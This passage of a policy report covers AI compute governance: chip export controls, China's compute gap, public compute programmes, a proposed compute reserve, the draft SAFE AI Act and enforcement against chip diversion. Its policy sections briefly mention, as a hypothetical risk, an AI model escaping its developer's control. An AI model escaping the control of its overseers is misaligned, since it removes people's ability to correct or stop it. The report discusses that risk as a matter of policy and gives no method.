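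The unenforced diffusion rule would have let companies order more than twice as much compute without a licence as the new threshold does. However, it applied to buyers in most of the world, while the new threshold applies only to computing for companies from restricted countries.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology. It is disputed whether the Act also gives BIS power over services that foreign companies provide from foreign data centres. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed that bill, but it has not become law. The rule also does not specify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences are an exception to.

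BIS's answer is that the rule regulates the chips and treats a new use as a transfer. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, since BIS can already refuse a sale over the buyer's intended use. It is weaker for a foreign operator that bought its chips legally years ago and now only wants to take on a new customer. An operator that depends on American chips may still comply, because suing BIS could put its next shipment at risk.

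### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip had about half the computing power of the average chip worldwide.

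Chinese developers also remotely use compute outside China. ChinaTalk estimates that this access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk expects the new rule, if BIS enforces it, to add about six months to the American lead.

The compute gap is visible in individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. Using satellite pictures and chip sales, it estimates that the site runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, the world's largest site.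 Epoch AI's newer, higher estimate for Colossus 2 would lower that share to 5 percent.

Huawei's chips also use more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's electricity supply for computing at 170 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 server needs about 840 watts for the same amount of computing. China has plenty of electricity, so the higher power use raises costs more than it limits computing capacity.

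Chinese developers have complained of shortages for years. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of catching up, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). More recently, Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Such statements deserve some caution, since companies can also use a chip shortage to excuse late products.

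### Chinese models all the same

China's models are much closer to American models than its share of compute would suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, recently scored 47, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

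A rough calculation shows why a large difference in compute may produce only a modest delay. Suppose China always has a seventh of America's compute, both countries' compute triples each year, and better algorithms double the usefulness of each unit of compute every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, or about 2.8-fold a year. China's effective compute then grows about 8.5-fold a year and reaches any given American level about eleven months after America does. This is only an illustration, because the leading developers may not have compute in the same ratio as their countries.

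ChinaTalk attributes much of the rest to Chinese developers following closely behind American ones. They can distil American models, read about methods that already work, and skip ideas that have already failed. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, also found signs that four Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. The strength of Chinese models is therefore partly evidence of gaps in the controls, and does not prove that chips are unimportant.

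### What the controls caused

American companies would have bought far more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls, because they had far more money. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. American companies' spending probably contributed more to the rise in the American share since 2024 than export rules did, because the rules already applied before the rise began. But Chinese companies might have planned to spend more if they could have bought better chips.

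Beijing has caused some of the shortage itself. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, by Heffernan, cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips. American controls may have made domestic chips more urgent for Beijing, but lifting the controls would not necessarily end its policy.

The delays of late 2026 are especially hard to interpret. American developers strengthened their defences against distillation around the time BIS tightened the rules on rented chips, and either change could slow Chinese developers. Artificial Analysis also changed its index, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' relative position. The new rule has applied for barely two weeks, which is too short to measure its effect on any model.

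The controls have had their clearest effect on chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and that its shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit:

| Huawei chips in 2026 | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Remaining stocks of Samsung memory, and smuggled memory |
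| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory that the controls now ban, and half use a slower substitute. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, also cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Without the controls, Huawei could have ordered memory from South Korea and processors from TSMC, which made many of the processors in the 910C.

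Controls on memory and equipment therefore explain much of Huawei's low output. Controls on finished chips explain some of China's compute shortage, but how much is uncertain. Their effect on the gap between American and Chinese models is even less certain.

### Whether the controls help Huawei in the long run

Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to build what it can no longer buy. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the controls to the American satellite controls of 1998, to which foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

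Huawei's output is growing from a low level. Epoch AI puts its expected output for 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4 percent as much. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, that share could stay around 1 percent through 2028. Even if it also smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China produces in 2028, the share would reach only about 11 percent.

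The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, replies that selling China more American chips would do little to slow Huawei. Huawei can't make enough chips to satisfy demand, and Beijing can reserve customers for it whatever the US allows. This argument makes sense while Huawei sells everything it can produce, but it is less convincing if production catches up with demand, because American chips would then compete directly with Huawei's.

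The critics have a better case over the longer term. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage in memory supply will shrink from 73 to 1 in 2026 to 11 to 1 in 2028, although Nvidia will also get more computing out of each unit of memory. The gap in value for money is already much smaller than the gap in total output. At likely prices, Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, and the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Chinese developers are also learning to use domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese internet company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China examines that claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

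The controls have probably encouraged China to build its own supply chain sooner while making each step harder. This may be a good trade-off for the United States if the next few years are decisive for AI, but it looks worse if the competition lasts for decades.

### Lost sales and influence

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia tells investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026. ASML has more to lose from tighter rules, since it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Opponents of the controls say such sales pay for research into the next generation of products.

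A separate argument concerns influence. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will win, so it recommends that the US sell chips, software and models abroad as a package. Customers that have built their systems around one company's chips find it expensive to switch.

Selling American chips does not guarantee that customers will use American models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud services and data centres also help Chinese models spread. The argument that chip sales give the United States influence is strongest for Brazil or Indonesia, which could choose either American or Chinese suppliers, and weakest for China, where the government is deliberately replacing American chips.

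Supporters of the controls think they are worth the lost sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Anthropic argues for tight controls because, in its view, democracies must stay ahead in AI. It would also gain commercially from them, since it competes with Chinese developers, just as Nvidia would gain from looser rules.

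### Harm to ordinary users

Rules based on a company's ownership apply regardless of what the company does. A data centre in Singapore needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese-owned drug company, even if the company only studies proteins. The rule for the five countries is broader still, since a Brazilian bank or hospital would need a licence to import a server with advanced chips. Operators with no Chinese customers also have to document whom they serve. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

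BIS limited the harm in several ways. The remote-access threshold is equivalent to 760 H100s, which cost $19 million at about $25,000 per chip, so most small businesses and research groups fall below it. Recommender systems are exempt, and a harmless project can apply for a licence. But a licence process with no published criteria is slow and unpredictable, so a data centre may find it simpler to turn Chinese customers away.

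Restrictions based on workload rather than ownership would affect fewer of these users. But the methods for checking workloads are still mostly prototypes, and a foreign operator could falsify the readings. Ownership is a cruder criterion but much easier to check.

### Controls that go out of date

Nvidia designed the H800 within months of the first controls, which shows how quickly a technical limit can fail. The remote-access rule is harder to avoid with a modified chip because it is based on total computing power, so using weaker chips only lets a customer rent more of them for the same total.

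Better chips and algorithms will still change the threshold's effect. Twelve million TPP is 760 H100s but only about 300 Blackwell chips, and the number will keep falling, so more companies will cross the threshold with ordinary purchases. If algorithmic progress keeps halving the compute a task needs every eight months, 760 H100s could do 27 months from now what takes 7,600 today. BIS may therefore face demands both to raise the threshold and to lower it, as with the legal thresholds for models.

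If the ceiling for chips that China may buy under licence stays at 21,000 TPP, these chips will fall further behind the newest ones each year, and the controls will become stricter without anyone deciding that they should. If BIS raises the ceiling to keep pace, China will get better chips and could build a more capable model with each generation.

### The AI Overwatch and Match Acts

Congress is close to writing stricter controls into law. Eastland reported that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, concerns tracking chips after export.

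As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would have given Congress at least 30 days' notice of certain licences, so that it could block them by joint resolution. A House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The bill has since become a ban on selling China chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the updated text as a permanent ban. The bill would also restrict remote access, which could give BIS's new rule the firmer legal basis it lacks.

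The Match Act would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, namely advanced etching tools and deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use an older technology than the extreme ultraviolet machines that China already can't buy. The version introduced in April gave US allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the US imposed its own on their companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). It would also cover a manufacturer's affiliates, so that a Chinese company could not buy equipment for an old factory and move it to an advanced one. Negotiators have since softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, and ASML would instead need American permission to service them.

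China has denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). President Trump has said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and the White House contributed the remote-access provisions, but by early November it had not endorsed the bills (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). If the bills fail this month, stricter controls are likely to return when Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*.

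## Supplying compute to chosen uses and setting the pace of AI development

Export controls deny compute to particular users. A government can also supply compute to people whose work it wants more of, or change how much is available to everyone.

### Public computing programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. Reviewers judge short proposals from research teams, and the successful teams get hours on government supercomputers or credits donated by companies.

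Britain's AI Research Resource works similarly, mainly through Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol. The European Union's AI factories are supercomputing centres that also provide advisers, and small companies and start-ups can use them for free. In India, private companies own the chips, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the bill when start-ups, universities or public bodies rent them.

These programmes are tiny compared with the largest private fleets. The figures below are for 2025.

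| Programme or company | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Shares of many machines | A few thousand |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s and about 1,000 Intel chips | About 6,300 |
| JUPITER, the largest machine in the EU's network | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | About 24,000 |
| India's subsidised chips | More than 38,000, of many types | About 38,000, if the average chip matches an H100 |
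| OpenAI (mostly rented) | Mostly Nvidia | 1.74 million |
| Google | Mostly its own TPUs | About 5 million |

The four public entries together come to less than 2 percent of Google's total. Britain has promised to increase its public capacity twentyfold by 2030, and the European Commission plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If those were Blackwell chips, one gigafactory would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of what Colossus 2 has now.

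A programme can be useful without a frontier cluster, because much research involves studying or adapting existing models. But officials have to choose between many small grants and a few large ones. The NAIRR pilot spread its computing over several hundred projects, while India gave a single start-up, Sarvam AI, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. At 35 percent of peak speed, that comes to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

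It is hard to tell how well either approach has worked, because the programmes mostly publish counts of projects, users and chip-hours, which do not show what the same people would have achieved without help. A fair test would compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. Sarvam released models with 30 and 105 billion parameters in February 2026, but Indian companies could already download strong Chinese models for free. The case for the subsidy therefore depends on how much India gains from building its own models for its own languages.

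### Safety and defence first

One way for officials to choose which uses to supply with compute is differential technological development, which puts protective inventions first. Its advocates do not assume that dangerous capabilities can be kept out of reach forever. As chips and algorithms improve, a capability that now takes a huge cluster will eventually run on hardware that nobody monitors. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the large, governable clusters to prepare before that happens.

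Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can find serious flaws in widely used software. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model trained with a tenth as much compute could do the same 27 months later, and many more groups could afford to build one. If the government pays for the first model to look for flaws in power grids, hospitals and popular software during those 27 months, engineers can fix many of the flaws before most attackers can find them. Sastry and colleagues mention subsidising inference for defenders, and possibly requiring developers to publish defensive tools they build with public compute.

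This approach has some support in Washington. The Institute for Progress has proposed a risk strategy for automated AI research that would speed up defensive and commercial uses. The institute also wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

Actual grants of compute for safety research are small. The NAIRR pilot's first call for proposals, in 2024, focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the pilot's first 35 projects included work on language model safety and deepfake detection. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, and Amazon added up to £5 million in cloud credits. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has lent safety researchers a cluster of 256 Nvidia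 A100s, equivalent in peak speed to about 80 H100s.

AI companies could provide far more compute. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team broke up less than a year later, and Jan Leike, who co-led it, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company kept its promise or force it to do so.

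Officials also have to decide what counts as defensive, and many defensive tools can have other uses. A model that finds software flaws so they can be repaired can also find them for attackers. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A grant for a narrow purpose, such as testing water companies' software, is easier to keep defensive than a general grant for "AI safety", although the general grant may lead to more important discoveries.

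### Poorer countries

A few rich countries host most of the large data centres. Sastry and colleagues see reasons to share compute more widely, since poorer countries could then build AI for their own needs and global inequality might increase less.

Sending chips to countries that lack compute would often achieve little, because large clusters also need reliable power, cooling, fast networks and engineers. Sastry and colleagues think that money and training for local infrastructure, perhaps shared by several countries, would do more in the long run. That would take years, but in the meantime cloud companies or governments could reserve part of their existing capacity and rent it out cheaply. One percent of Google's compute would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents, more than India's whole programme.

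However, reserved capacity leaves control with the country that hosts the data centre. A university in Nairobi that depends on a data centre in Virginia could lose access if US policy changed. Local data centres avoid this risk, but a state with few inspectors may struggle to prevent theft, resale or misuse. If suppliers refused every country with a weak administration, most of the countries excluded would be poor.

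### A joint international laboratory

The physics laboratory CERN lets countries share equipment that few of them could afford alone. A "CERN for AI" would let them share a large computing cluster. Sastry and colleagues describe several versions. One would provide computing time to any big research project, another would train frontier models itself, and the narrowest would study only how to understand and control AI.

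Rival states have worked together in this way before. CERN had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, and the seven members of the fusion project ITER include the United States, China and Russia.

Such a laboratory might also help rivals trust each other. Each country would add chips in stages, continuing only if the others did too, and chips in the shared cluster could not be used to train a secret model elsewhere. If China had put 500,000 of its roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents into a joint cluster at the end of 2025, it would have had about 600,000 left for other work. But the 1.1 million figure excludes smuggled chips, so reassuring rivals would require a much better count of China's chips than anyone has.

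The laboratory would also have to decide who could use its models. It could keep the weights at one site and let members use them over a network, which would protect the weights but give the host country great influence. Sending a copy to each member would spread that influence, but every copy would be another target for thieves.

Supporters of a single, well-guarded project argue that it would be easier to make safe than ten competing ones, and that decisions affecting all of humanity should not rest with private companies. The main objection is that if an oppressive government gained control of the only frontier laboratory, no competitor could check it. Sastry and colleagues note that supporters have not agreed on how to govern such a body, and call its design an open question. A laboratory limited to safety research would avoid much of the danger of concentrated control, because commercial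 developers would continue their work and nobody would have to trust the laboratory with a monopoly.

### Whether compute is the right thing to give

Many economists prefer giving people money to giving them goods, because recipients usually know best what they need. A laboratory with $1 million might rather hire five engineers for a year than buy 40 H100s. Compute grants can also commit researchers to compute-intensive methods.

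Giving compute has some practical advantages over giving cash. A government that buys for hundreds of projects can probably get a better price than each project could alone. It can also see whether recipients are using the machines and take back idle hours. During a shortage, cash may not help universities much, because companies can outbid them. The case for giving compute is therefore stronger when chips are scarce than when anyone can rent them by the hour.

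Computing time doesn't help people who lack the skills to use it. Musser and colleagues surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in 2023 and found that they often considered talent a tighter constraint than hardware. This supports the European practice of providing advisers along with the machines, and counts against judging a programme's success by its number of chips.

Officials may also choose badly. They can favour well-known institutions, divide computing time among so many projects that none can do much, or support risky research without checking it. They can also change their minds. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, and ten months later it promised £750 million for a machine in the same city. A researcher planning a five-year project could not have relied on either decision. Independent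 reviewers and multi-year budgets would reduce these problems, but they also make it harder to redirect compute when the technology changes.

### Priority for American buyers

A government can favour some buyers without spending anything by requiring sellers to serve them first. Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) proposed this in the GAIN AI Act of September 2025. The bill states that American buyers were waiting many months for the latest chips while chip companies sold to countries under a US arms embargo (Congressional Record, 2025).

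Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 chips to a company in Beijing at $25,000 each. Under the bill, Nvidia would first have to publish the price and quantity and wait at least 15 business days. If an American start-up asked for 500 chips and a university for 100, Nvidia would have to fill both orders at that price, and only the other 9,400 chips could go to Beijing.

Nvidia would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for the chip or a comparable one, that it did not foresee the sale creating a backlog, and that the Chinese buyer was not getting better terms. The Commerce Department would have to refuse the licence if Nvidia did not certify all three. During a shortage, the backlog clause would matter far more than the 15 days, because unfilled American orders would block the whole sale. The bill would then work much like an export ban that lasted until the shortage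 ended.

The Senate passed a version of the bill in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. According to Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, that version also required sellers to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their home market. Microsoft and the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

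Opponents doubted that there was a serious shortage and warned that foreign customers would turn to Chinese chips. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop the measure, which the administration thought would undermine its plan to sell American technology around the world. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill that December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a massive lobbying win for Nvidia.

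A weaker version of the idea survived in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American users, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) presents this as the GAIN AI Act's core principle in practice. But the rule does not require sellers to offer the chips to Americans first, so a university would have no way to claim one. Nvidia has halted its H200 shipments to China, so there is little evidence of how well the certificates work.

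Even the original bill would have done little for the small buyers its supporters talked about. It gave American buyers priority over foreign ones but gave universities no priority over Microsoft, which could have bought the same chips at the same price. A law meant to help universities and start-ups would need to reserve a share of the chips for them or subsidise the price.

### A production cap and a compute reserve

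Priority rules change who gets the chips. A government could also try to slow AI development as a whole by limiting how many chips reach the market.

The simplest method is to cap the number of AI chips that manufacturers may make each year. Sastry and colleagues call this crude. Prices would rise, and universities and small companies would suffer first. Chipmakers would probably lose profits and fight the cap. They would also build fewer factories, so a government that later wanted more chips could have to wait years for them. And a cap would not direct chips to safer uses, since they would go to whoever could pay most.

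A compute reserve is meant to avoid some of these problems. A government, or a group of governments, would buy a share of new chips at the market price and release them later, so manufacturers would keep their sales and their reason to build factories. The reserve would regularly review how fast AI was advancing and how well safety measures were keeping up. In one version that Sastry and colleagues sketch, customers would receive half of what they ordered over six months, and the reserve would buy the other half and keep it for at least another six months.

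Suppose 20 million H100-equivalents are in use worldwide, 10 million are sold each year, and the reserve holds back half of all new chips.

| | Without a reserve | With a reserve: in use | With a reserve: held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 million | 20 million | 0 |
| After one year | 30 million | 25 million | 5 million |
| After two years | 40 million | 30 million | 10 million |

The stock of chips in use reaches 30 million after two years instead of one. This delays AI capabilities by less than a year, because algorithms keep improving. If they double the usefulness of each chip every eight months, developers need just under 14 months to reach the effective compute they would otherwise have had after 12, and about 27 months to reach what they would have had after 24. The true delay could be longer, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms, but a reserve that held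 back half of all new chips would still delay capabilities by months rather than years.

Buying 5 million chips a year at $25,000 per H100-equivalent would cost taxpayers $125 billion annually, 50% more than Microsoft spent on AI in 2025. AI developers and their customers would also pay more, because the same number of buyers would be competing for half as many chips. Chipmakers would earn more, since they would sell everything they made at a higher price.

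The held chips would lose value as better ones appeared. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, a chip held for two years would be worth roughly half its purchase price by the time it was released. The loss on the first year's purchase would be more than $60 billion. The actual market is also growing faster than in the example. Half of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would cost about $144 billion even at $12,500 per H100-equivalent.

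The reserve could recover some of the money by renting out its chips for work that does not speed up AI, such as graphics or climate modelling. It would then need data centres to house them and a reliable way to check that customers were not training large models, whereas chips kept in a warehouse would be easier to monitor but earn nothing.

A government reserve of AI chips would resemble the US oil reserve and central banks' adjustment of the money supply, but chips, unlike oil, become obsolete within a few years. Releasing stored chips would also speed up AI development, and a government might find it hard to resist doing so during a recession or an arms race. Sastry and colleagues present the reserve as a possibility to explore, and note that societies rarely trust policymakers to set the pace of an entire technical field.

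### The draft SAFE AI Act

Another way to control the pace is to regulate developers directly. In November 2026, three members of Congress published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers.

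*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models. This is the most unusual part of the draft, and the sponsors' announcement does not mention it. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers together would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement. Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call this the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development.

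Compute is one of the inputs CAISI might limit, for example by telling a developer to use no more than three times as much in its largest training run each year as the year before. A company that had used 6 × 10^26 FLOP could use up to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP the next year. Inspectors could check this from chip records. However, a company that kept to the limit could still make faster progress through better algorithms, more reinforcement learning or more compute at inference. Bounds on capability would cover these gains too, but they need a scale for measuring capability. Benchmark scores are a poor scale because developers can train for the tests and top scores soon reach the maximum.

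The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Most other measures would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP when the bill passes would take about 2 × 10^25 when the limits begin.

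The draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and President Trump has opposed slowing AI down. After the heads of several leading AI companies supported a slower pace in September 2026, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the companies then signed an accord with the president that relied mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits. The new Democratic majority in Congress would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

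### Whether one country's restraint is futile

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the United States may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this as an argument against a full pause but not against slowing down. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, in November 2026 Amodei proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

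On this view, the size of the American lead limits how much delay is safe. If the lead is six to seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, one wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and a half of it. A second wait for the next generation could use up most of the rest if Chinese developers kept up their current pace.

Chinese developers might not be able to take full advantage of an American delay, because they depend partly on distilling American models and copying American methods. With fewer new American models, they would have less to copy, and they would still be short of chips. A modest delay would therefore probably shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay. This argument fails for a long pause, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up with the last American model and then have to make advances on their own, as some American companies do now.

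Other lawmakers want to stop AI development rather than slow it down. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would forbid training any system with more than 10^25 operations until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Its sponsors answer the objection that a pause would be futile by combining it with export controls and a search for international agreements, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). But the American pause would begin before any agreement existed, and China would have less reason to sign one if the United States had already stopped.

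None of this applies to risks that arise inside the United States. If an American model escaped its developer's control or helped a terrorist design a pathogen, Americans would suffer even if China were far behind. Restraint therefore looks less futile if the main danger is a country's own AI rather than a rival's.

### Who would hold the power

An agency that decides how many chips reach the market, or how fast a company may improve its models, can determine whether firms worth hundreds of billions of dollars succeed or fail. Officials could misuse that power by favouring companies that support the president, releasing chips just before an election, or keeping the best ones for the army and the intelligence services. A government that held half of each year's new chips in reserve could also become the most powerful AI developer in the world, even if it created the reserve for another purpose.

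The companies might capture the agency instead. A limit on growth tends to protect whoever is ahead. If one developer has used 6 × 10^26 FLOP and a competitor 10^26, and both may triple their compute each year, the first can keep its sixfold lead. A single ceiling of, say, 10^27 FLOP would let the competitor catch up. The leading developers know much more about their models than any regulator does, and would have a strong incentive to argue for the rule that suits them.

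Fear of abuse has become less hypothetical in 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the US government forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The administration had banned the company from the Pentagon four months earlier. LawAI, a legal think tank, criticised the government for improvising with powers designed for other purposes, and for giving Anthropic no due process, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's Fable model. It took no position on whether the controls were wise.

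This episode supports both sides of the argument. It shows that officials will use broad powers against a single company at short notice, but also that they can do so without a new law, so refusing to pass one does not protect developers. LawAI concludes that Congress should write clear rules as soon as possible.

Anthropic's draft bill contains some of the strictest safeguards. As CNA describes it, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only a federal judge in Washington could order one. The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

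Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks it is reasonable to limit emergency powers if one does not trust the president, because those powers are the easiest to abuse against a disfavoured company. The blogger thezvi quotes this view in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, but suspects that Anthropic fears having rules enforced against it more than it fears a government too weak to enforce them on everyone.

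Requiring a court order is a better safeguard for emergency action than for limits on the pace of AI development. A judge can decide whether one model poses an imminent danger, but a pacing limit is useful before any particular model is known to be dangerous. Pacing limits need a different safeguard, such as published criteria that apply to every company above a certain size, with a right of appeal. For a compute reserve, Sastry and colleagues point to the example of central banks, which governments insulate from party politics and private interests. They also suggest that the reserve publish in advance the safety measures that would lead it to release more chips.

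A compute reserve would start without the kind of record through which central banks earned their independence over decades. It would also have no agreed measure of how dangerous AI has become, whereas central banks work with inflation figures that anyone can check. Running the reserve jointly with other countries would make it harder for one president to misuse, but each member would have to trust the others with part of its chip supply.

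## Catching and punishing violations

Limits on compute do little unless someone catches violators. Most enforcement experience so far comes from diversion, moving chips from an approved buyer or place to a forbidden one.

### From a lead to a penalty

Investigators first need a lead, such as an order that looks too big for the buyer, a gap in trade records, or a tip. Singapore's fraud case over servers with Nvidia chips began with an anonymous tip, according to Fortune (2025). Once they have a lead, investigators ask suppliers for sales records, follow the payments, and visit the place where the chips are supposed to be. In the United States, the export-control bureau BIS and the FBI do most of this work, and they need help from local authorities when the chips are abroad.

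To win a criminal conviction, American prosecutors must prove that chips went to a forbidden destination without a licence and that the defendant knowingly broke the law. Showing that chips are missing is not enough, and a seller who believed a customer's forged papers has committed no crime. A conviction can bring 20 years in prison. BIS can impose a civil fine without proving intent, usually up to twice the value of the transaction.

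BIS can also cut off a company's supply without going to court by putting it on the Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American goods and seldom get one. A committee of officials from several departments adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, according to the Federal Register (2024).

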